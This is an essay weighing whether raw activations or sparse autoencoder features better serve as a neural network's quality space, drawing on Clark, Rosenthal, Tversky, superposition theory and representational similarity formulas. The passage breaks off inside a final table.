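# Sparse dictionary features or raw activations as the quality space of a neural network

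## Quality spaces, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A quality space is an ordering of mental qualities, such as colours, pitches or tastes, in which distance represents how different two qualities are, or how easily a perceiver can tell them apart. In a quality space for colour, orange lies between red and yellow and far from turquoise. The idea draws on more than a century of psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception varies with physical stimuli. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, names the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal as its pioneers in consciousness research. Like other mathematical spaces, a quality space consists of a set of points and relations between them, such as distance.

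An artificial neural network also has internal states that are more or less similar to each other, so one can ask what its quality space would be. The answer depends on which similarities count. One can measure distances between the network's raw activations, which are the lists of numbers that one of its layers produces for each input. Or one can compare the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes each activation as a combination of a few features. The two methods can give different results for which inputs are similar. Neither method shows whether a network has conscious states.

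### From telling apart to distance

Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, starts from experiments on stimuli but holds that the points of the space are qualities. Physically different mixtures of light, known as metamers, can look the same shade of orange. So orange lies between red and yellow because of a pattern in people's discriminations, not because 600 nanometres lies between 580 and 620. If patch x matches patch y, and y matches z, but x and z look different, then y belongs between x and z. Enough results of this kind fix an order, and for coloured lights or small patches under controlled laboratory conditions the order needs three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. A wider sample of stimuli may need more dimensions. Brown is missing from the laboratory space because things look brown only against a bright surround.

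Clark then identifies each quality by its place in the order. Orange is, roughly, the colour midway between red and yellow that resembles either of them more than it resembles turquoise. Red, yellow and turquoise are defined in the same way, so each definition depends on the others. The definitions don't mention stimuli, because people with normal colour vision share the pattern of relations among colours but disagree about which stimuli have which colour. When an experimenter asks for a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, two people will each pick the same chip every time, but their chips will differ, and one person's pure green may look bluish to the other.

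Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, gives a more explicit method for determining the distances. Its unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can detect. In practice, an experimenter counts two stimuli as distinct if the participant indicates a difference on a fixed share of trials, sometimes 50 percent and sometimes more.

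1. Pick any colour stimulus and vary it physically, in as many ways as possible, until the participant can just tell the new one from the old.
2. Repeat from each new stimulus, working outward one just noticeable difference at a time. Where further variation yields something the participant cannot perceive at all, the space has an edge.
3. Take the number of just noticeable differences between two stimuli as the measure of how unlike they are.
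4. Carry the resulting map over from the stimuli to the mental qualities, on the ground that nobody could tell two stimuli apart if both produced the same quality.

If twenty steps lead from a certain red to a certain orange and forty lead from that red to a yellow, the red is more like the orange than the yellow. The steps need not be physically equal in size. Rosenthal claims that the number of steps is the only measure of similarity. In the raw data, one sample can be just noticeably different from a second without the reverse holding, which Rosenthal treats as ordinary measurement noise with standard corrections.

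Rosenthal objects that Clark's spaces rest on introspective judgements of similarity between conscious qualities, which are less reliable and harder to check than judgements about stimuli. The objection seems only partly fair, because Clark's account of how the order arises begins with matching and discrimination trials on stimuli, and only the finished definitions leave the stimuli out. The two accounts still differ, since Clark defines a quality by its similarity relations across the whole space, while Rosenthal uses only the few neighbours from which it is barely discriminable and derives longer distances by chaining those local steps. Rosenthal's version transfers more easily to a network, because an investigator can control the inputs and test which ones the network discriminates without relying on self-reports.

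The last step of the recipe, from stimuli to inner states, deserves a closer look, because the trouble with networks starts there. Clark supports it with an argument about information. Sensory states sit between the sense organs and the behaviour that shows a discrimination. If two stimuli produced the same sensory state, nothing further along could separate them again. So the inner states must differ in at least as many ways as the discriminations do. They could differ in more, and Clark sets that possibility aside as unparsimonious. The argument also leaves open which inner variables do the work. Three dimensions suffice for laboratory colours, but hue, saturation and brightness are only one choice of three. On the standard model of colour vision the nervous system uses a different set, with one axis running from red to green, another from yellow to blue, and a third from white to black.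 Clark remarks that no theorist would have guessed this in advance. In a network, where every internal number is open to inspection, there is far more structure than any set of discriminations requires, and somebody has to decide which part of it to read as the space. (Whether a quality space needs distinct dimensions at all is a further question.)

### Qualities without consciousness

Rosenthal (2023) argues in *Qualities and Consciousness* that a system can have mental qualities without being conscious of them. He cites experiments with masked stimuli, which a second stimulus hides from awareness. People guess the colours of masked stimuli with more than 80 percent accuracy while reporting that they saw nothing, and the unseen colours affect their later responses. In another experiment, by Diana Raffman, participants judged two neighbouring colour patches to be the same and then adjusted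 a disk to match them. Their settings shifted with the wavelength of the patches, even across pairs they had just called identical, so their perception registered differences that their conscious judgement missed.

An opponent can reply that unconscious discrimination is merely nonmental processing. Rosenthal answers that the same processing could then explain conscious discrimination too, leaving conscious qualities with no role in the explanation. This answer works only if the same kind of state explains both, which someone who thinks consciousness is built into every mental quality may deny. On either view, having a quality space does not make a network conscious. Rosenthal takes the space to describe what a system can discriminate, and needs a separate theory to determine whether any of the states in it are conscious. His opponents would count an ordering of a network's states as an ordering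 of mental qualities only if the network were already conscious.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic terms. A neuron's activation is the value it takes for a given input. A layer with m neurons therefore yields m numbers per input, which are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional activation space. That point, before any decomposition, is the raw activation, written y here.

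A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as "contains red" or "is in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the term. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before humans do. The paper tentatively settles on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

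They also assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An input in which several features are present then produces a weighted sum of their directions. With n features, whose values form a list z, and with the n directions as the columns of a matrix A, the sum is

y = Az

This is the notation used in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), which calls a representation superposed when A has fewer rows than columns (m < n), meaning that the layer holds more features than it has neurons. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the n directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires both that the directions overlap and that a single procedure can recover the feature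 values to within a stated tolerance. The second condition matters because a long list of values can always be compressed into a shorter one, but the original values can't always be recovered.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues show with colours how it can be lost. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: the amounts of red, green and blue in a patch. The features are assigned directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, with red pointing along (1, 0). A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) then lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) lands on the same point, because its green and blue partly cancel its red. The two colours share one activation, so nothing downstream can distinguish them.

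If at most two of the three features can be present at once, each point in the plane stands for exactly one colour. Salmon and white need all three features, so this scheme can't represent them. Features that are usually absent are called sparse. Sparsity makes the packing workable because most of the combinations that would collide seldom or never occur.

Shi and colleagues quantify the effect in an even smaller case. Two features, each independently present with probability p, share a single neuron. One raises its value by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². This method recovers a share of 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent when p is 0.01. No linear method recovers more than 50 percent, however rare the features.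 The better method needs the nonlinear step of setting negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU that many networks already apply.

A space with more dimensions can hold many more features with little interference between them because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that exact recovery is possible if at most k of n features are active at a time and A roughly preserves distances between sparse lists. A random A will very probably meet this condition if the number of neurons is on the order of k·ln(n/k). For ten active features out of ten thousand, that formula gives about 70 neurons, up to a constant factor.

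Guarantees of this kind show that a network could use superposition. To see whether training would produce it, Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. This is still hard to judge because researchers choose the features in a toy model, whereas those in a trained language model, as Shi and colleagues stress, are usually unknown and have to be estimated.

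### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, a natural move is to search for a set of directions that would explain them. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Those units are its latents, and their number, K, is the dictionary size, usually much larger than m. For each activation y it computes

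c = ReLU(Ey + b)

ŷ = Dc + b′

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per latent, and each row measures how strongly y matches a certain pattern. The offset b shifts the result, so a negative entry in b works as a threshold, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The output is the code c, a list of K values, most of them zero.

The second line is the decoder. Each column dᵢ of D is the decoder direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, then sums the results and a constant offset b′ to get ŷ, an approximation of the original activation. This has the same form as y = Az, with estimated directions in place of A and the code in place of the unknown feature values.

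Training adjusts E, D and both offsets to minimize the average of the following loss over a large collection of activations. This version comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that sums the values of the active latents, each weighted by the length of its direction. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every value in the code and lengthening the directions to compensate. The investigator sets λ, which controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Other designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many latents may be active.

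The three-colour example shows what the second term does. Suppose the dictionary consists of the true red, green and blue directions, each of length 1, and the activation is (1/3, 0). The codes for dark red and salmon both reconstruct this activation perfectly, but the second term is λ/3 for dark red and 7λ/3 for salmon. The loss is therefore lower for dark red, even if the patch was salmon. Sparsity is an assumption about the world that the investigator builds into the method, and the codes are correct only to the extent that this assumption is.

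Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A comparison of codes may therefore miss up to 35 percent of the variance.

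Templeton and colleagues call their units "features", but Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because it is an open question whether a unit matches a feature of the network. The investigator also chooses the dictionary size, K, while the number of features the network has, n, is unknown. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering the true structure is a separate goal. With artificial data, a researcher can compare the learned directions with the ones that generated the data, but a language model has no known set of directions to compare against.

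Even if the dictionary is perfect and every latent is a true feature, we still have to choose whether two states count as alike when their activations are close or when they share features. The two criteria disagree in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. Consider three inputs that each activate one feature, at three corners in a row. No two inputs share a feature, so by their features all three pairs are equally unlike. We can compare their activations by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Neighbouring corners score about 0.31 and the outer two about −0.81, so the middle input is fairly close to both of the others, which are nearly opposite to each other. If later layers filter out this overlap, as the ReLU and a negative offset can do in the toy model, then it is a by-product of storing five features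 in two dimensions and doesn't belong in a quality space. If later layers respond to it, the network in effect treats neighbouring corners as more alike, and a quality space that leaves this out misdescribes the network.

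## What a space must satisfy to count as a quality space

Whether the overlap between neighbouring corners of the pentagon belongs in a quality space depends partly on what counts as a quality space. That standard is best set before measuring anything, because an investigator who sets it afterwards can pick whichever similarities they prefer. The hardest part is deciding whether a quality space needs distinct, meaningful dimensions. A sparse autoencoder gives each activation a position on thousands or millions of axes, one per latent, and people can often label these latents. Raw activations also have axes, one per neuron, but under superposition a single neuron seldom corresponds to a single feature. So the dictionary looks like the better space if distinct, meaningful dimensions are required.

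### Distances leave the axes free

Building a whole quality space by counting just noticeable differences one at a time would take far too long, as Rosenthal concedes. The practical shortcut is multidimensional scaling, which starts from a table of dissimilarities between samples and looks for positions whose distances reproduce the table. In the simplest version, the table holds squared distances and the procedure has two steps.

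1. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply by −½. The result, B, is a table of inner products between the samples' positions, measured from their common centre.
2. Find a matrix X, with one row of coordinates per sample, such that XXᵀ = B.

The second step has many solutions. Any rotation Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

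(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ = B

and every rotated arrangement fits the data exactly as well as the original. Software has to draw the map some way up, and it usually puts the direction of greatest spread along the horizontal, but that is a convention. If a researcher then calls the horizontal axis "warmth", the label comes from the researcher and not from the similarities.

The same holds for the codes of a sparse autoencoder. Rotating all the codes together leaves every straight-line distance between them unchanged, but the new coordinates no longer correspond to latents, and most of them are no longer zero. For example, rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). So if only distances matter, the labelled axes add nothing by themselves, and neither does sparseness, which is a property of the code relative to its axes. The dictionary could still matter by changing the distances,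 since two codes may be closer together or further apart than the activations they came from, but an investigator could record the new distances without keeping the labels.

Scaling can work from distances or from triads, in which a participant finds one sample more like a second than a third. Rosenthal distrusts most ways of obtaining these comparisons. One could train a response to one stimulus and see which other stimuli also trigger it, but different responses would probably generalise differently. One could record how often participants confuse two samples, but he doubts that confusion rates are robust enough. Asking people directly works for orange, which is plainly more like red than like green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Rosenthal accepts scaled maps for practical and illustrative purposes but keeps just noticeable differences as the theoretical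 standard.

If a quality space has distances but no axes, the distances alone must be enough to tell the qualities apart. Rosenthal points out that if a quality space had an axis of symmetry, the qualities on one side would have the same relations as those on the other, so the space would represent them as identical. A code in which each input activates exactly one latent, always at the same strength, is an extreme case. Every two inputs are equally far apart, so swapping any two would leave all the distances unchanged, and the distances couldn't determine which one is red. Real inputs activate many latents in uneven patterns, which should break the symmetry. The problem is also less severe on the version of the quality space hypothesis that Fleming and Shea (2024) describe, in which relations make up only part of what an experience is like, because something else could distinguish two qualities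 that have the same relations.

### Integral and separable dimensions

Rotating a space's axes leaves its distances unchanged only if distance is Euclidean, or straight-line. Work by the psychologists Wendell Garner and Roger Shepard suggests that Euclidean distance fits some pairs of properties but not others. In Garner's experiments, participants sorted stimuli as fast as they could by one property while another varied at random. Random changes in saturation slow people down when they sort colour patches by brightness, but changes in the tilt of a line inside a circle hardly slow them down when they sort the circles by size. Garner called pairs like brightness and saturation integral, and pairs like size and tilt separable.

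Shepard connected the distinction to distance. If two stimuli differ by Δ₁ on one dimension and by Δ₂ on the other, the distance between them is roughly

√(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) for integral dimensions (Euclidean)

|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| for separable dimensions (city-block)

The second rule takes its name from walking around a city on a grid of streets, where nobody can cut the corner.

Suppose circle B differs from circle A by 5 units of size, while circle C differs from A by 3 units of size and 4 of tilt. Suppose we then rotate the axes so that one runs from A to C.

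| Axes | Rule | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and tilt | Euclidean | 5 | 5 |
| Size and tilt | City-block | 5 | 7 |
| Turned | Euclidean | 5 | 5 |
| Turned | City-block | 7 | 5 |

Changing the axes reverses which circle is more like A under the city-block rule but makes no difference under the Euclidean rule. So when a perceiver's similarities follow the city-block rule, the data determine the axes, and a map with the wrong axes gives wrong predictions.

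An investigator could in principle use Rosenthal's method of small steps to find out which rule applies. The investigator starts from one stimulus and marks the smallest detectable change in every direction, counting the smallest detectable change in size or tilt alone as one unit. If differences in size and tilt add up, half a unit of each is enough to notice, and the boundary of what the participant can't detect is a diamond with its corners on the two axes. If the Euclidean rule holds, the participant needs about 0.71 of a unit of each, and the boundary is a circle, which has no corners and so no preferred axes. Counting steps outward gives city-block distances in the first case and Euclidean distances in the second. An investigator can therefore test whether a space has real axes, though in practice the answer is often a matter of degree and can shift with what participants attend to.

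Colour is the standard example of a quality space, but its dimensions are integral, so requiring every quality space to have distinct dimensions would exclude it. The nervous system's red–green and blue–yellow axes don't justify the requirement, because a mechanism can have axes that don't show up in the similarities. It seems more reasonable to require axes only where the system's discriminations depend on them. A dictionary's axes can then be right or wrong. Measuring city-block distance between codes amounts to predicting that differences on separate latents add up in the network's own discriminations, which may be true for some latents and false for others.

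A related dispute is over which differences belong in the space. Clark argues that a tone with the same qualities could come from a different place, so its apparent location is not one of its qualities. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that location is distinct from pitch, timbre and loudness. Listeners can discriminate sounds by where they come from, so he gives locations a separate quality space within each sense. The senses themselves can be separated without appealing to axes, because no sound is just noticeably different from a colour. An image network mixes the colour of a patch with its position. On either view, position shouldn't contribute to the distances in the network's colour space.

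### Similarity as shared features

Amos Tversky made a more radical case for identifiable features in his 1977 paper *Features of Similarity*. He described each object as a set of features instead of a point, and defined the similarity of a to b as

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more.

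Let a be red, round and shiny, let b be red and round, and let f count features. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, but the similarity of b to a is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot behave like this. Tversky found such asymmetries in people's judgements. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. He also argued that similarity can violate the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common.

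In Tversky's model, the choice of a dictionary's axes would matter. His formula depends on which features two objects share, and "shared feature" loses its meaning once the features are rotated into mixtures, so the formula needs the particular list of features that a sparse autoencoder is meant to supply. The model includes a city-block space as a special case. When θ = 0 and α = β = 1, dissimilarity is the number of features that only one of the two objects has, which is the city-block distance between two lists of ones and zeros marking each object's features.

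It is less clear that the model describes a quality space. Under the formula, an object's similarity to itself is θ f(A), so an object with many features resembles itself more than one with few, but in a space built from discriminations, everything is at distance zero from itself. To tell two stimuli apart, a perceiver needs a feature they don't share. Shared features matter only indirectly, for example by making a small difference harder to spot. Comparing countries also draws on much knowledge that matching colours doesn't. Asymmetry is still worth checking for. Rosenthal treats it as measurement noise in just noticeable differences, but noise shouldn't favour the same direction every time. If a network's discriminations are consistently asymmetric, no distance over activations or codes will capture them fully.

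Tversky's model also takes the list of features as given. Two lists can yield different similarities for the same pair of objects, and the formula doesn't determine which list is right. So a dictionary doesn't qualify as the quality space just because its features can be used in the formula.

### Sparse and smooth coding

Another possible requirement, that the coding be sparse and smooth, comes from research on AI consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) describes a method for deriving indicators from neuroscientific theories and using them to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious. The original 2023 list had fourteen indicators, including "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'".

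This indicator comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, which holds that a perceptual state becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism marks it as reliable rather than as noise. The theory uses quality spaces to explain why conscious states feel the way they do. It also holds that there is no consciousness without qualities, which would make a quality space necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The 2023 list made the weaker claim that systems with more of the indicators are better candidates for consciousness. The 2025 version allows for indicators from future theories, so the list can change. Neither version uses the indicator to define a quality space.

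Sparse coding means that only a few neurons respond to each stimulus. Smooth coding means that similar stimuli get similar patterns of activity. In the visual cortex, scarlet and crimson activate partly overlapping groups of neurons, while blue activates a rather different group. On the theory, sparseness lets a monitoring mechanism in the prefrontal cortex refer to a sensory state by its "address", the set of active neurons, and smoothness lets it infer how alike two states are from their addresses. The mantis shrimp's visual system, by contrast, codes colours as absolute categories, each either present or absent, so in its coding red is no more like purple than like green.

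The indicator joins the two properties, but they contribute different things. Consider three ways of coding hues around the colour circle:

- A dense code has two units, which record the sine and cosine of the hue angle.
- A sparse and smooth code has one unit for every ten degrees. Each unit has the value 1 at its own hue and 0.5 at the hues ten degrees to either side.
- A categorical code has the same units, but each responds only to its own hue.

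The Euclidean distances between codes come out as follows.

| Difference in hue | Dense | Sparse and smooth | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 1.73 | 1.41 |

The order comes from smoothness, not sparseness, since the dense code orders the hues well and the categorical code, which is the sparsest, doesn't order them at all. Sparseness also makes large differences indistinguishable when two codes are compared directly, because hues 30 degrees or more apart share no active units and so all get the same distance. One can still recover the longer distances by chaining short steps, as Rosenthal does.

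Sparseness may provide easier access. In the fruit fly, a small set of olfactory neurons projects to a much larger set, only a few of which are active at a time, and this helps with finding similar odours and recognising new ones. A sparse autoencoder performs a similar expansion, but unlike the fly's larger set of neurons, it isn't part of the system whose states it encodes. Sparseness could therefore be evidence about how a system reads its own states if the system produces the sparse code itself, but it shouldn't be a condition on the quality space.

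The 2023 discussion of the indicator treated smoothness as easy to meet because every layer of a deep network has a continuous range of possible activations. This seems too quick, since a continuous space can still hold a categorical code. For example, the activations for all hues could fall at six separate points. To meet the smoothness condition, the network's activations must change gradually as the hue does. Dictionaries raise the same question, since an autoencoder might turn a gradual change into a series of separate latents.

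### Matching mental spaces to physical ones

The last step of Rosenthal's construction applies the map of stimuli to the mental qualities. Clark traces the idea to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A sensation of a red apple has a counterpart property, red*, rather than being red itself, and the starred properties resemble and differ from one another as the colours of objects do. Many who define mental qualities by their role in perception go further and hold that mental spaces are homomorphic to the spaces of physical properties they help to discriminate, meaning that relations among the items in one space carry over to their counterparts in the other.

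One objection to this view is largely empirical. The visual system appears to have a limited range of responses, which it reallocates to suit the scene. Suppose it had a hundred levels of response to light. In a dim room it would spread them over a narrow band of low intensities, and in sunlight over a band of much higher ones. The same response would then stand for different intensities at different times, so no fixed map from physical values to mental ones would be right. People are also much better at detecting changes in a surface's relative luminance (how bright it is compared with its surroundings) than changes in its absolute luminance. Both findings fit an alternative view that gives a central role to edges and other visual discontinuities. Encoding sensory information this way is also more efficient.

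Part of the objection concerns the chains of matches from which Clark builds his order, where x matches y and y matches z but x and z look different. If two patches match only when they produce the same quality, then x and z must produce the same quality too, and a perceiver couldn't tell them apart. Defenders of the homomorphism have to add that some distinct qualities are too close together to tell apart, and the objection is that nothing else supports this addition. If perceivers respond to differences across an edge, the chains are no longer puzzling, because two differences can each be too weak to register while their sum is strong enough.

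Rosenthal doesn't answer this objection directly, but his account offers two replies. He represents each set of indiscriminable stimuli as a tiny region, not a point, and lets the regions overlap, so that y can share one region with x and another with z. He also expects occasional failures of this kind in any very fine measurement. The first reply is better. The second understates the problem, because a perceiver with a fixed threshold will produce these failures wherever the stimuli are close enough together.

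Context is a harder problem. Rosenthal notes that a grey banana can look slightly yellow and that a patch's surroundings can change its apparent hue. He answers that a quality space lists the qualities a person can have, not when each will occur, and that careful testing can avoid such effects. This answer works for special illusions, but less well if vision normally operates by adjusting to the scene. Neural networks often make a comparable adjustment, using normalisation steps that rescale each activation vector relative to its own average and spread. An investigator should therefore hold the context fixed and compare the space with what the network can discriminate in that context, not with wavelengths or pixel values.

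### A checklist

An ordering of a network's internal states should meet four conditions before anyone calls it the network's quality space.

1. It predicts discriminations. Inputs that the network can barely tell apart lie close together, and inputs that it separates easily lie far apart. Where its discriminations depend on particular axes, the space has those axes. Otherwise the distances are enough.
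2. It is smooth where the qualities are. A gradual change in hue traces a gradual path through the space. Properties that really are all-or-nothing may jump.
3. It doesn't depend on the investigator's settings. Rosenthal equates objectivity with maximum reliability between observers. By that standard, two people who study the same network should find the same distances, up to a change of scale, even if they chose different dictionary sizes or random seeds. Two networks may still differ, as two people do.
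4. The system uses it. Later stages of the network respond to the similarities in question, so that they affect what the network does and are not merely patterns that an outside observer can compute.

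## How superposition distorts similarity between raw activations

The most direct way to get a quality space from a network is to pick a layer and measure the distances between its activations. This avoids much of the trouble with the investigator's settings, because there is no dictionary size or random seed to choose. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) propose something similar. They aim to define sentience precisely enough for engineers to build it, and they call a system functionally sentient if it processes sensory signals that are both assertoric (the system can't easily ignore them) and qualitative. A qualitative signal must be immediately available to the system, reflect the system's own state, and have a place in a well-defined similarity structure. They don't argue that such a system would be fully conscious in the way people are.

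For the similarity structure they turn to the layers of a deep network. Every layer already has a smooth space of activations, so they take the similarity of two states to be the Euclidean distance between two points. The position of a stimulus then determines how similar it is to every other stimulus. They add that networks seem to generalise to new inputs because of this smoothness, and that the pairwise dissimilarities in vision networks resemble those in the visual cortex. Both points suggest that the space is useful on the whole, but they don't guarantee that any particular distance reflects what the two states represent. (The definition allows for other distance measures, so it could survive the failure of this one.)

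### Five unrelated features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents five unrelated features of a text: it is in French, mentions a dog, contains a date, rhymes, or quotes a price. The layer arranges them in that order in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. If each text has only one of the features, texts with adjacent features have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and texts with non-adjacent features have one of −0.81. By raw similarity, French texts are therefore more like texts that mention a dog than like texts that contain a date.

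The meanings of the features don't explain this. If training had produced the order French, date, price, dog, rhyme, all the neighbours would have been non-neighbours and vice versa, and the network could have read each feature just as well. Five features can be arranged around a circle in twelve ways, and any two of them are neighbours in half of those.

Combinations of features can distort similarity even more. The directions for French and for dates lie on either side of the direction for dogs, and their sum points exactly along it. A French text with a date therefore has an activation that points in the same direction as the activation for a text about dogs.

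| Compared with a French text that has a date | Features in common | Distance between feature lists | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text with only a date | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A text with only a dog | 0 | 1.73 | 0.38 |

The French text's features are closer to those of the other text with a date, but its activation is much closer to that of the text about the dog. A network could tolerate this packing only if French texts with dates were rare in its training data, or if confusing them with texts about dogs did little harm. Even then, an investigator who relied on raw distances would get the wrong neighbour. For example, Demin and colleagues suggest that a pain signal should lie further than some threshold from every other sensory signal, and packing alone could put a signal on the wrong side of that threshold.

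### The general formula

Liu and colleagues derive what happens for any number of features. If the activation for input i is yᵢ = Azᵢ, the inner product of two activations is

yᵢᵀyⱼ = (Azᵢ)ᵀ(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA

G is the Gram matrix. Its entry in row p and column q is the inner product of the directions for features p and q, so it records how much every pair of features overlaps. If all the directions have length 1, the formula splits into two sums:

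zᵢᵀGzⱼ = Σₚ zᵢₚzⱼₚ + Σₚ≠q zᵢₚzⱼq(aₚ · a_q)

The sum on the left is the similarity of the two feature lists. The sum on the right is interference, which comes from pairs of different features whose directions overlap. The same matrix determines Euclidean distances, because

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² = (zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀG(zᵢ − zⱼ)

Raw similarity equals feature similarity for all inputs only if G is the identity matrix. Under superposition, G can't be the identity, because G has rank at most m and the identity has rank n > m.

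Calling the interference a distortion takes the feature lists as the standard. Liu and colleagues don't consider measures on raw activations flawed; they think these measures capture something other than shared features. For a quality space, the right standard depends on what later layers do with the overlap.

### Two networks with the same features

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know what superposition does to comparisons between networks. A common method is representational similarity analysis. The investigator computes a similarity matrix for each network, which lists the similarity of every pair of inputs, and then correlates the entries of the two matrices. For two networks that encode the same features through projections Aₐ and A_b, their theorem gives the correlation as approximately

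Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²))

Tr(GₐG_b) is the sum of the products of matching entries of Gₐ and G_b. The feature values no longer appear in the score, so it depends only on how the two networks pack their features.

The proof assumes that the features have zero mean and equal variance and are uncorrelated. The entries of each similarity matrix then also average about zero, so the covariance between the two matrices' entries is the average of zᵢᵀGₐzⱼzⱼᵀG_bzᵢ. Averaging zⱼzⱼᵀ over many inputs gives the identity matrix, which leaves zᵢᵀGₐG_bzᵢ, whose average is Tr(GₐG_b). Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), another standard way to compare networks, has the same limit.

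Multiplying the two pentagons' Gram matrices entry by entry gives each row one diagonal product of 1 × 1 = 1 and four off-diagonal products of 0.31 × −0.81, or about −0.25 each. Each row sums to zero, so two networks that represent the same five features with equal accuracy get an alignment score of zero.

For networks with independent random projections, Liu and colleagues find that the expected score is about m/n when there are far fewer neurons than features. When the entries of A are Gaussian, their more exact expression is m/(m + n + 1). These predictions closely matched their simulations, which used 1,000 features, 16,384 inputs, between 2 and 64 features active at a time, and 200 random pairs of projections for each width.

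These scores can be very low even when the features remain recoverable. With 64 active features, the compressed-sensing estimate of the number of neurons needed to recover them, k·ln(n/k), is 176, up to a constant factor, and the formula predicts a score of 0.15 at that width. With two active features, the estimate is 12 neurons and the predicted score is 0.01. Scores rise again when Liu and colleagues compare sparse autoencoder codes instead of activations.

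They also found that superposition can put pairs of networks in the wrong order. They simulated networks with 1,000 features each, varied the share of features that two networks had in common from 70 to 100 percent, and varied the width of one network. Some pairs with only partial overlap scored higher than a pair with complete overlap, because the networks in the completely matching pair were more compressed. For random projections, the expected score is roughly

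u / √((1 + l/mₐ)(1 + l/m_b))

where l is the number of features in each network and u is the share they have in common. In one of the simulated settings, where 5 percent of features are active, a network with 449 neurons and one with 150 neurons that share every feature should score about 0.20. Two networks with 449 neurons that share only 70 percent of their features should score about 0.22.

### One network and its own features

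A quality space belongs to a single network, so the more relevant comparison is between its raw similarities and the similarities of its own features. The theorem covers this case too, because nothing in the derivation requires the second network to compress anything. Let the second projection be the identity, so that its "activations" are the feature values themselves. The theorem then becomes

correlation ≈ Tr(G) / √(n·Tr(G²))

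Suppose the n directions are random and have length 1. Each diagonal entry of G is 1, so Tr(G) = n. The squared inner product of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so Tr(G²) is about n + n(n − 1)/m. Substituting both gives

correlation ≈ 1/√(1 + n/m)

With eight features per neuron, this correlation is 1/√9, or 1/3. Feature similarity then accounts for only a ninth of the variance in raw similarity, and interference accounts for the rest. This also explains why the correlation between two networks' similarities is m/(m + n). If each network's similarities correlate at 1/3 with the true ones, and their errors are independent, the two sets should correlate at 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which matches the formula.

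By this measure, training can't find a much better packing than chance does. G has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so Tr(G)² can't exceed m·Tr(G²), and the correlation can't exceed √(m/n) for any choice of directions.

| Features per neuron | Random directions | Best possible packing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
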